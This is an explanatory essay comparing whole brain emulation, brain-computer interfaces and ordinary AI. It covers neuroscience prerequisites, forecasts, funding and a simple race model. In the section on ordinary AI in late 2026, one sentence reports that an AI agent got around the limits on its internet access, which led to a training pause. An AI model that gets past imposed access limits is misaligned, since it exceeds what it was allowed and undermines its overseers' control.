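The cochlear implant, which Hanson used as evidence that models can leave out a lot, shows why the purpose of a replacement matters. A microphone picks up sound, a processor splits it into frequency bands, and at most about two dozen electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve in place of roughly 3,500 sensory cells. Chirimuuta explains that the auditory cortex must adapt to this much coarser signal before the person can follow speech, and that children born deaf do best if they receive the implant before age two, when the brain is most plastic. Adults who lost their hearing later in life often find speech hard to understand on the first day and much easier months later. The implant would do badly in a replacement test on the first day and well after a year, mostly because the brain had changed.

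The implant's success is still useful to an engineer building a machine that understands speech, because it shows that a small number of frequency bands carries enough information. But the rest of the machine has to be able to learn, as the patient's brain did, because a part that works only when a living brain compensates for it may be useless in a machine that can't do the same.

A faithful copy of a musician would need better hearing than a cochlear implant provides. Implants convey pitch poorly, so music often sounds unpleasant or unrecognisable through them. A copy with this kind of hearing might hold a normal conversation but hear a familiar symphony as noise. It would be a good substitute for the musician in many jobs, but it wouldn't react to the symphony as she would have.

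The gap between reproducing what a brain part does and copying a particular person is wider when the part stores memories. A machine that only has to store information can use an ordinary database instead of a hippocampus. A person with a perfect artificial hippocampus, built from an average of many brains, might form new memories normally but lose whatever the old tissue had stored. The builders would then have found the mechanism without copying the person. To test whether they had copied the person, they would have to ask the patient, before any retraining, about something that only the lost tissue could have recorded.

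## Does either route depend on the other, and would partial results arrive first?

Emulation probably depends on interfaces in the broad sense, because its builders need instruments that record from living neurons. It doesn't depend on the implants that patients use. Interfaces can keep improving without emulation. Both routes have produced partial results, such as the fly models and the memory prosthesis, and people disagree about how useful better ones would be to AI developers.

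### What an emulation needs from living brains

In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Koene expected an emulation to need a map fine enough to show synapses and the thinnest fibres, and a large-scale record of electrical activity. He thought researchers were less likely to have to map every protein in the brain, though they would have to study proteins thoroughly in representative samples. He called this strictly a hunch.

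His plan is to divide the brain into small pieces, work out each piece's rule from the signals that enter and leave it, and join the pieces according to the wiring. He cites Berger's hippocampal device as an example of doing this for one piece. For a whole brain, researchers would have to record at every boundary between pieces, and recording already lags far behind wiring maps.

Koene, who ran a neural-interface company at the time, recommended using implants in more groups of patients. He argued that medical use would speed up the development of tools with most of the specifications that emulation requires. He didn't claim that the patients' own recordings would fill the gap, though implants seem a natural way to do that because people carry them for years.

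Recordings from brain implants almost certainly wouldn't provide the data needed for whole brain emulation. Neuralink's implant records at best one neuron in 86 million, while imaging in a zebrafish larva covers about three-quarters of the brain. The two methods produce similar amounts of data. An implant whose software counts spikes 50 times a second yields about 50,000 numbers a second, and the fish imaging yields 70,000 to 80,000. But a modeller can usually see from the fish imaging what a neuron's partners were doing when it fired, whereas an implant in a person misses nearly all of those partners.

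Implants record individual spikes, which whole-brain imaging is too slow to show, and their users can say what they were trying to do. They would be most valuable to emulation if a user donated their brain. After the person's death, researchers could map the tissue around the electrodes and compare wiring with recorded activity in the same human cells, as the zebrafish team is doing in fish. If each of 1,024 electrodes can detect neurons up to 130 micrometres away, and these regions don't overlap, together they cover about 9 cubic millimetres, nine times the volume of the largest human sample anyone has mapped. But the tissue would contain roughly 150,000 neurons, of which the implant would have distinguished about a thousand. The data would be enough to test a model of human cortex but not to supply its parameters.

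Koene wanted better instruments, especially wireless recorders that float freely in the tissue. A Berkeley prototype called neural dust was then 126 micrometres across. Marblestone and colleagues guessed that an implant could safely displace 1% of a human brain's volume, enough space for about six million cubes of that size. At ten neurons each, they would record 60 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the total. To cover the whole brain within the same volume, still at ten neurons each, the recorders would have to be about 11 micrometres across, roughly the size of a neuron's cell body.

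If Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to infer neurons' behaviour from scans worked, researchers wouldn't need to record from most neurons. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that strength is only one electrical property. Slower changes, in a cell's shape or the activity of its genes, would be harder to infer. If the method could be extended to these changes, researchers would need recordings only from samples of each cell type. Animals and slices of tissue could provide most of those recordings, so patients' implants would hardly matter.

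### Probes the size of a synapse

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that emulation depends on nanoscale probes, which nobody has built. Large numbers of them would sit in the tissue and record at a scale finer than the cell. Eth thinks researchers must observe what happens inside synapses, in a living brain and on a large scale, because neurons compute inside their dendrites and axons as well as between cells, and use some 200 neuromodulators. Existing instruments need dead tissue, are too coarse, or follow only a few cells.

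Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of dead tissue, combined with experiments on neurons outside the body, could be enough for emulation. Eth doubts it because cells often behave differently in a dish. But such experiments are at least affordable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post of rough estimates, puts the cost of a million measurements of how cultured neurons change at about $100 million, and of 100 million measurements at $5 to $10 billion. Researchers could then check the results with probes in a few living animals, which seems a likelier use for probes than filling a human brain with them. These probes would count as interfaces, so emulation could depend on interfaces even if no person had one implanted.

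Eth also argues that probes would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Emulation needs a great deal of detail about the brain, which it probably couldn't get without probes. Neuromorphic AI could probably do without them, because it needs only general concepts and its developers can fill any gaps with their own algorithms. If neuroscience advances faster than probe technology, neuromorphic AI is likely to come first.

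Eth thinks probes would make neuromorphic AI less likely overall, even though they would also help it compete with AI designed from scratch. His reason is that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together, while AI from scratch is probably further from both. Suppose neuromorphic AI would arrive in 40 years and emulation in 43. If probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation would arrive two years before neuromorphic AI. A five-year shift is less likely to change the order of neuromorphic AI and AI from scratch if they are decades apart.

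The weak point in this argument is the assumption that probes would speed up emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Suppose the first probes showed how synapses in the cortex decide what to store. An AI developer could try the idea the following week, while an emulation team would still need models of all the other cells and a complete scan. So probes might help neuromorphic AI sooner, even if emulation is impossible without them.

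Interfaces could also depend on emulation. Some people hope to connect AI so closely to a human brain that the AI carries out the person's wishes. Eth points out that this would be much easier with an emulated brain, because engineers could connect the two in software, and that an emulation might also run fast enough to keep up with the AI. The most ambitious hybrids might therefore have to wait for emulation, although interfaces that move a cursor or restore speech do not.

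### Growing into an artificial cortex

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose using an interface to avoid the scan. They imagine an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that works with the living brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. As the brain ages and fails, the exocortex takes over its functions. Eventually the person exists only in the exocortex, and a computer can copy them. Sotala and Valpola think this may be the easiest route to uploading, or moving a human mind into software.

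The proposal assumes that nearly all of the cortex uses variations of one algorithm, so engineers wouldn't have to discover hundreds of separate ones. The evidence for this is fairly good. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed visual representations. People who receive images as a pattern of touch on the tongue begin to experience the sensation as sight. Mice with an added gene for another light-sensitive pigment learn to see more colours.

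Sotala and Valpola also assume that scientists already understand fairly well how the cortex processes information and directs attention. In the model they rely on, called biased competition, each area of the cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas favour one of them, so the areas tend to settle on the same object. An exocortex that joined in this competition would share the person's attention. Because areas of the cortex also pass information to one another, the exocortex could gradually acquire what the brain knows. In a 2010 experiment that was a small step in this direction, rats learned to adjust the output of their motor cortex according to feedback that electrodes delivered to their visual cortex.

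The hardware for an exocortex is a long way off. Between 200 and 250 million fibres join the two halves of the brain, and Sotala and Valpola expect an exocortex to need at least millions of connections. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand. Reaching 200 million would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or roughly 45 to 125 years at the two growth rates used earlier for recording. An exocortex would have to write to the brain as well as read from it. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that engineers would also have to replace the parts of the brain outside the cortex.

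Memories are another problem, as they were for the artificial hippocampus. The brain would probably have to recall a memory before the exocortex could learn it, so any memory the person didn't recall in those years would be lost when the tissue died.

The most serious difficulty is that the proposal requires understanding how the cortex works, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers who knew the cortical algorithm well enough to build more cortex could build a cortex that wasn't connected to a person and train it on data. That would be neuromorphic AI, and they would probably have it running long before anyone's mind had moved into an exocortex.

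### Why useful pieces might come first

Something similar could happen on the way to an ordinary emulation. The argument in the 2026 forum post goes roughly as follows:

1. An emulation needs many things to be right at once, including the cell models, the update rules, the wiring and the chemistry.
2. Some of these are much easier to study than others, so researchers will solve them at different times.
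3. Each solution gives them something usable before the rest are ready, such as an accurate long-term model of one neuron.
4. AI developers don't need a system that resembles a brain. They can take the piece that works, replace whatever is missing with ordinary engineering, and train the combination until it performs well.
5. They are also better equipped to turn such pieces into products, so they may benefit long before a whole brain runs.

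Suppose an emulation has ten necessary parts, and researchers have an even chance of solving each in the next decade, independently of the others. They then have a 0.1% chance of solving all ten and a 99.9% chance of solving at least one. The first three steps are therefore hard to dispute. The fourth is much less certain, because a solved part may be of no use to AI.

Researchers and patients may benefit before AI developers do. Schons values emulation models as research tools because scientists can manipulate them freely, yet the models keep much of the realism of living tissue. Koene told Muehlhauser about a "parallel track" in which engineers would build useful prostheses for patients, one piece of brain at a time.

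Bostrom argued in The Conversation in 2014 that emulation technology would produce a distorted, roughly human mind before a faithful one, and that the work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before producing either. He considered this spillover a bad outcome because developers who borrow from biology can succeed without fully understanding what they have built, which he compared to a student copying a classmate's exam answers. According to Eth, Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch even if emulation would be safer.

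The forum post goes further and argues that emulation research is harmful by default. A finished emulation of a person would be very helpful, according to the post, because it would start with human values. But solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would mostly help AI developers build powerful systems that lack those values. The post rejects several ways around this. A project that continued in secret until it produced a human emulation would face too many practical difficulties. A team that tried to copy the brain without learning anything about it would still create tools for copying small pieces of cortex.

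A team could also leave out the update rules, which AI developers would probably want most. But the model would then behave correctly for perhaps 30 seconds, form no lasting memories, and be about as useful as a language model. The author's best point is that the update rules are both the most dangerous part to reveal and the part that makes an emulation worth having.

Gaps in the data make the problem worse, because modellers often fill them with whatever settings make the whole model perform well. The post cites two fly models from 2024 that were partly trained this way, one on a task and the other on behaviour. A model of a human brain built like this might act like a person for half a minute and then drift away from human behaviour, because it would learn by rules that no human brain uses. Further training could make it more capable without making it more like a human.

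### Which pieces would AI developers want?

One commenter who wants more research on wiring maps objected that the post treats all brain research alike. The commenter argued that the cortex is mostly a learning system, and that a connectome records what an animal has learned at one moment, not how it learns. Language models are already excellent at applying existing knowledge, so AI developers would want to know how a brain works out something new. They already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a complete map would add little. The commenter also thought copying a brain without understanding it was too impractical to worry about, because even the fastest computer can't run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate every transistor.

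The *Pong* comparison shows only that a very detailed copy would be slow. The distinction between wiring and learning is more persuasive, and suggests that the risk described in the forum post comes mainly from work on update rules, and much less from imaging and mapping brains. The post's author is less sure about connectomics than about the general case, and relies on the broader claim that any project close to a complete emulation must already have solved something powerful.

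Another commenter pointed out that AI developers can inspect every activation in their own networks and still have no theory of intelligence, so they are unlikely to get one by looking at neurons. The author replied that developers might not need a theory. They could take a working mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train it. Nobody knows whether this would work. A mouse's cortex gets its signals and motives from the rest of the mouse's brain, and a network a thousand times larger might fail to learn. Still, the reply is reasonable, because trial and error has often worked in AI before anyone could explain the result.

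The same commenter thought leaks hardly mattered, since AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brains. The author answered that emulation is worth pursuing only if it would give computers an ability that AI lacks. In that case, the project must create the ability at some point, and others could take it. This argument works against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but not against those who want to preserve a particular person, because that person's memories and character would be worth a great deal to them and almost nothing to an AI company.

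### Brain recordings as training data

AI developers might also use data from brains without extracting any mechanism. A third commenter on the forum post describes training a large network on brain data, an approach closer to the one behind large language models. The commenter expects the network to produce copies of human behaviour that are accurate for a certain number of seconds, and suggests combining many copies that could consult one another. The data might come from ultrasound, which can already map blood vessels throughout the head when microbubbles are injected. A company called Merge is working on sharper methods that might eventually distinguish single neurons.

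Recordings are attractive because text mostly contains the results of people's thinking, whereas brain activity might also reveal the steps they didn't write down. Neuralink has more than 50,000 hours of recordings, or 180 million seconds. If the participants had expressed 10 bits every second, the total would be 1.8 billion bits. At about one bit per character of English, this equals the text of some 3,000 books, while language models train on trillions of words. The recordings themselves contain far more data, but what they reveal depends on where the electrodes are. They come mainly from areas that control movement, so they probably reveal a lot about how someone tried to move a cursor and very little about why.

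Recordings from many regions, made while people solved difficult problems, would be more promising. The resulting network would still be a simulation, and the commenter expects that learning anything about the brain from it would be hard. The post's author asks what a copy that lasts 30 seconds would add to current AI, and nobody in the discussion gives a convincing answer. If it would add something, AI developers would get that benefit through interfaces, since this approach needs large amounts of recorded activity but no connectome.

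### Would interface research help AI in the same way?

AI developers can borrow little from most interface research, because the decoders are ordinary machine learning. But the forum post's author worries that better interfaces could make the brain's algorithms easier to reach. The author would accept this downside if interfaces offered a good way to make people more intelligent, but doesn't see how they would.

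Replacing brain parts is riskier in this respect than reading from them. The current memory prosthesis stores nothing, but a device that replaced a lost hippocampus would have to form lasting memories after a single experience, as people do. Such a device would be a partial emulation built for medical reasons. It would be a large step towards whole brain emulation, and an AI company might also find it extremely useful.

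If the learning claim is right, neuromorphic AI should benefit well before emulation does. Eth's distinction between concepts and details applies here too, since AI can use a general principle without the biological details. For example, the monkeys that learned a new decoder kept a trace of it in patterns of activity that didn't affect the old skill. An engineer could try this in an artificial network within weeks, using any learning rule that gave the right result. Someone building an emulation needs to know the rule the monkey's synapses actually follow, and then the human version for every relevant type of cell.

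### How much has AI taken from neuroscience?

All of this assumes that brains still have something to teach AI developers, and the history gives only weak support for that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies 20 major innovations in AI by how much they owe to neuroscience:

| Influence of neuroscience | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | Neural networks as a concept (1958); convolutional networks, used for images (1989) |
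| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning, a way to learn from rewards (1988); attention, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input (2014) |
| None | 13 | Backpropagation, the usual way to work out how each connection should change (1986); the transformer, the design behind most language models (2017) |

Neuroscience had no influence on anything in the list from 2015 onwards, and even the weak cases for its influence are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning came from psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a similar signal in dopamine cells nearly a decade later. Engineers had the idea first, as they did with the one-way paths found in the monkeys' motor cortex.

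The post then estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. It assumes that neuroscience is responsible for 3% of AI progress and that the investment equals 7% of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience. The gain is

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

More cautious and more generous assumptions give a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The author also considers the possibility that AI progress stalls and a discovery about the brain restarts it. A 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years would raise the share of progress from 3% to 10%, and the gain to about two and a half days.

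These numbers are very rough. The author had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write most of the appendix they come from. The post also gives two totals for relevant neuroscience spending, $1 to $2 billion a year and $2 to $4 billion a year, and using the larger one would halve the result. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds before a grant of this size mattered much to AI.

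Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $30 billion would bring AI forward by 240 days. It probably wouldn't, because a programme that large would be many times the size of the existing field and might waste much of the money. It might also lead to a discovery that ordinary neuroscience wouldn't have produced for decades.

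The forum post accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI and explains this by how little neuroscientists have worked out so far. On this view, past influence is a poor guide to what would happen if a project came close to success. That is a fair reply, and the two posts disagree less than they seem to, since one estimates the effect of a modest grant and the other is about a project that has nearly succeeded. But a nearly complete emulation would help AI developers only if it could do something their own systems still couldn't. If ordinary AI keeps improving without help from neuroscience, developers will have less and less to gain from an emulation.

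## How do forecasters compare the two routes?

Forecasters rarely compare emulation with interfaces. Predictions for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125, but hardly anyone has estimated when interfaces would produce machine intelligence. Those who compare emulation with ordinary AI usually expect AI to come first.

Forecasters estimate dates for emulation by listing its prerequisites, extending cost trends, simulating many possible futures and asking experts. These methods rest on different assumptions, so a date means little unless the reader knows how the forecaster arrived at it.

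### Listing what has to happen

Forecasters can list the technologies emulation needs and estimate the odds of having each by a certain year. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked whether emulation would arrive by 2063. They listed four requirements: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and environment for it. They thought the biggest uncertainties were whether anyone would develop tiny probes to collect data in living brains and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They judged the most likely of their four scenarios to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

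This is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely of four scenarios may have a probability only just above 25%. Suppose instead that each of the four technologies has an 80% chance of being ready by 2063. If the chances are independent, the probability of having all four is

0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 41%.

If the same advances would produce all four technologies, the answer could be as high as 80%. Forecasters using this method therefore have to estimate how closely the technologies depend on one another, which is harder to judge than the odds of each.

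The list may also be too short. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation needs, and that slow progress on just one of the others could delay it. Adding two more independent requirements at 80% each would reduce the 41% to 26%. Alstott thinks forecasters can often identify such bottlenecks early, even from noisy predictions, and that researchers could achieve emulation sooner by working on them first.

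### Extending the cost trend

Forecasters who work from cost extend a falling price trend to the year when someone could afford the whole project. That year depends heavily on the budget. The cost of mapping one neuron has halved roughly every five years and is now about $100 for small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses a budget of $100 billion for a human wiring map, or $1.16 per neuron, which the past trend would reach in about 2057. With a budget of $1 billion, the same trend gives a date of about 2090. Neither date allows for the extra tissue around each human neuron.

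Cost trends can also change suddenly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Schons, who remembers finding emulation absurd at the time, now sees a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at any of these prices.

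Schons bases his dates for emulation on technological trends and conversations with experts. He expects an accurate model of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years if the field gets about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic. The mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

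The mouse date looks too early. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a complete map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, or until 2036 to 2041. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) says that recording the activity of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. To have a mouse emulation in the 2030s, researchers would need the map early and have to infer most of the brain's activity from dead tissue, which nobody has shown to work.

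### Simulating many possible futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, didn't commit himself to one budget or one level of detail. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Each of his 100,000 runs works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a level of detail, usually near electrophysiology. This determines C, the computing power that an emulation needs.
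2. Draw a budget B for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. The curve fits past data and eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when M(t) × B reaches C.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 when large-scale work on scanning begins. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
5. Draw the time neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This has a standard deviation of 30 years.

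Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

T = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>).

The model's median date for whole brain emulation is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% are before 2040. These figures exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never become powerful enough, and the model assumes that neuroscientists can eventually interpret the brain scan.

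Sandberg's choice of data and curve for computing power can alone shift the model's median date for emulation by more than fifty years. An earlier version of the model used different hardware data and had a median of 2059, though in 51% of its runs the hardware was never good enough. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the curve made the cost of computing fall to a floor within decades and stay there. When Sandberg tried a simple exponential curve with no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because this curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000.

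The model also seems wrong about which requirement will arrive last. Hardware arrives last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in only 8%. Sandberg assumed that scanning was an engineering project comparable to the Human Genome Project and set no budget for it. But the first scan could cost about $100 billion, and data are now scarcer than computing power. A median of 2064 could still be about right if these errors happen to cancel out. Sandberg warns readers to treat the predictions very cautiously, since the model largely combines his own guesses.

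The order in which the technologies for emulation mature would affect how much time people have to prepare. If hardware comes last, emulations of smaller animals should give plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a human emulation could appear suddenly after decades of apparent failure, when computers might already be powerful enough to run many copies.

### Asking experts

Expert surveys don't require building a model, but they rely on the experts having a good mental one. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 who had either published on the physical basis of memory or presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The median participant expected an emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

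Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the others responded, so the participants may not be typical. They disagreed about what an emulation would have to copy. About 70% thought that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, but there was no consensus on how fine a scan would have to be to read a memory. The median participant gave about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation.

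Users of the forecasting website Metaculus need no expertise in neuroscience to make predictions. In October 2025, the median of 173 users' forecasts on its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. A smaller group expected the first emulation to cost about $7,600 for each hour it experiences. That is well below the $40,000 that renting 20,000 chips would cost today, which makes sense if emulation is decades away.

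| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | 2029–2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, with delays | Not given | 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Sandberg, median | Not given | Not given | 2064 |
| Metaculus, median | Not given | Not given | 2073 |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |

Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists disagree about when even the first animal brain will be emulated. He expects a fly or fish emulation at least ten years before they expect a worm emulation, though they may have had a stricter standard in mind. If a well-funded field still has no convincing fly or fish emulation in 2034, there will be little reason to believe his dates for mice and humans.

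Older forecasts differed just as much. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation should be possible before the middle of this century. In 2019, Koene told Tech Brew that he would be "astonished" by even a simple mouse upload within 20 years, and equally astonished if nobody had emulated a human brain within a century.

Some old forecasts are about human-like machines in general rather than either route. AI Impacts describes a 2005 survey of 26 technology experts whose median date for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085, but such machines could be ordinary AI. Potter told AI Impacts in 2015 that it would take more than a hundred years to build a robot butler that could convince people it was human. Building one wouldn't require copying anyone's brain, and an emulation would also need a body to do the job.

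### Why interfaces have no date

Forecasters can predict a date for emulation because it has a fairly clear endpoint, though people may disagree about whether a particular model is accurate enough.

Nobody has agreed on a similar endpoint for interfaces. An implant that doubles the typing speed of the one before is an improvement, but it doesn't show how close interfaces are to machine intelligence. Past trends suggest that implants could record a million neurons in roughly 26 to 70 years, but nobody knows whether recording that many would make anyone more intelligent.

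A forecasting site could adapt the chess player's test by asking when a person with an implant will solve research problems that neither the same person with a screen nor the AI alone can solve. For the learning claim, it could ask when a leading AI system will use a mechanism that researchers first found through an interface. None of the forecasts described here answers either question.

Bostrom ranked the paths to superintelligence. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, he doubted interfaces but thought that biological enhancement of human intelligence might produce a weak form of superintelligence. Smarter people and better networks and organisations could also speed up work on AI and emulation. A commenter on the visualization was surprised that interfaces ranked so low, since a hybrid ought to combine the best aspects of brains and machines. But if the machine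 becomes better at everything that matters, as happened in chess, a hybrid may do no better than the machine alone.

Ranking the routes as rivals also overlooks that better recording from interfaces would bring emulation sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist then at Caltech, called interfaces crucial for emulating how a whole brain functions.

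### Who is paying for each route?

Emulation is a very small field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it. At the Foresight workshop, whose aims included finding ways to speed up the field, the three winning projects received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, or about $800 million a year, excluding medical research. Only a small part of that went to emulation.

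By contrast, the interface company Neuralink announced in June 2025 that it had raised $650 million in a single funding round, more than six times what Schons thinks the field needs to emulate a fly or a fish.

Investors have good reasons for the difference. A company that makes a better implant can hope to sell it to patients even if it reveals nothing about intelligence. Koene told Tech Brew that emulation isn't a field for quick money or for products whose value is easy to define, which makes it hard to find support outside basic research. A complete wiring map of half a mouse brain may be useful to neuroscientists, but it won't reproduce the animal's behavior.

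Schons thinks supporters of emulation must show that their work would be valuable beyond basic research. He points to the Human Genome Project, which by one estimate returned to the economy 140 times what it cost. The comparison is encouraging but selective, because researchers knew fairly well what a finished genome would look like. Schons acknowledges that the EU's Human Brain Project cost roughly €1 billion over a decade, and that several of the original goals of this line of work were harder to reach than expected.

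Emulation must also compete with ordinary AI for money. Jacob Cannell, another speaker at the workshop, argued that emulation would make economic sense only if it cost no more in total than an equally capable AI. His argument applies to investors who want cheap digital workers. People who want to preserve themselves might pay far more, but probably not until the technology worked.

Most neuroscientists aren't trying to build human-level AI by any route. Potter guessed in 2015 that only about 20 of the 30,000 people at the Society for Neuroscience meeting had that goal. He thought progress could be much faster if funders changed their priorities. Forecasts that extrapolate from past trends may therefore be too pessimistic if governments or companies decide to pay for emulation.

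### Ordinary AI in late 2026

Ordinary AI is advancing much faster than either route from the brain. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). It doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months, whereas the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has recently doubled about every two and a half years.

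The two trends measure different things, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Success on well-defined software tasks also doesn't guarantee competence at every job. But the speed of improvement is hard to dismiss, and AI companies have far more money to continue it. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' combined investment plans, which come to about $2 billion a day. Schons's mouse emulation would cost about half of one day's investment.

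Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI will reach the human level. In July 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date applies only if AI meets that definition before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

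Safety problems could delay AI too. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A long pause across the industry would give emulation more time, but none has happened yet.

AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that most researchers expect the first human-level AI to come from a route other than emulation. It compares the question to asking in 1900 whether the first flying machine would flap its wings like a bird. What people learned from birds helped them build a much simpler machine with fixed wings. Hanson, the best-known exception, still expected as of 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap human-level AI, mainly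 because he thinks the other forms could take more than a century.

### Emulation on an AI timetable

Some researchers think emulation should try to catch up. In a talk on uploading at the 2023 Foresight workshop, the computer scientist David Dalrymple assumed AI was about ten years away. His motive was safety. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explains that uploading could let people who work on AI safety think much faster, and that a copied person might be easier to trust than a language model.

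Dalrymple rejected ultrasound-read wireless recorders and electron microscopy of stained membranes. According to the Foresight Institute, he preferred expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels on the receptors, and wanted automated equipment to image many slices in parallel. Experiments on living slices of human brain and small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue would show how the labelled structures behave. AI would then use the scan to fill in the model's parameters.

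The plan uses AI for work it does well, and tracing software has improved a great deal since 2023. Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole project as much, because emulation has dozens of steps that must happen in order, and many involve handling tissue. Better software doesn't make a chemical soak into a brain any faster. New experiments might also show that a scan needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

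Another speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, was even more optimistic. He discussed uploading a human brain within five years, by 2028, and thought someone could image all its synapses in a year for less than $100 million. More than three years later, the largest human sample mapped in enough detail to show synapses is still one cubic millimetre. According to AISafety.info, the plan discussed in the davidad dialogue aims for 2040. That date is more believable, but it is eight years after Metaculus's date for AI.

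### A race between emulation and AI

A simple calculation shows how much the forecasts for AI affect emulation's chances. Suppose each technology has the same chance of arriving every year until it does. If the median wait for emulation is m<sub>E</sub> years and the median wait for AI is m<sub>AI</sub>, their yearly rates are ln 2 ÷ m<sub>E</sub> and ln 2 ÷ m<sub>AI</sub>. The chance that emulation comes first is its share of the combined rate, which simplifies to

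P = m<sub>AI</sub> ÷ (m<sub>E</sub> + m<sub>AI</sub>).

Sandberg's median date for emulation, 2064, is 38 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AI 24 years away, which gives emulation a 24 ÷ (24 + 38) ≈ 39% chance of coming first. If AI is six years away, as Metaculus forecasts, the chance is 6 ÷ (6 + 38) ≈ 14%. Later dates for emulation would lower these chances further.

| Median date for emulation | Wait | If AI's median is 24 years | If AI's median is 6 years |
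|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg: 2064 | 38 years | 39% | 14% |
| Metaculus: 2073 | 47 years | 34% | 11% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues: 2125 | 99 years | 20% | 6% |

Someone like Hanson, who might give AI a median wait of 100 years, would get a 72% chance that emulation comes first, using Sandberg's date for emulation. Forecasters therefore disagree about which comes first mostly because they disagree about when AI will arrive.

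The assumption of a constant yearly chance is much too kind to emulation. With a median of 38 years, the chance of a human emulation within ten years would be

1 − 2<sup>−10/38</sup> ≈ 17%.

Nobody has yet emulated a worm, so a one-in-six chance of emulating a human by 2036 isn't credible. The assumption behind that figure also gives 23% by 2040, nearly ten times the 2.4% in Sandberg's simulation. Emulation requires many steps that aren't finished, so its chance should be close to zero now and rise later. AI may have fewer steps left, because today's systems already do a lot of human work.

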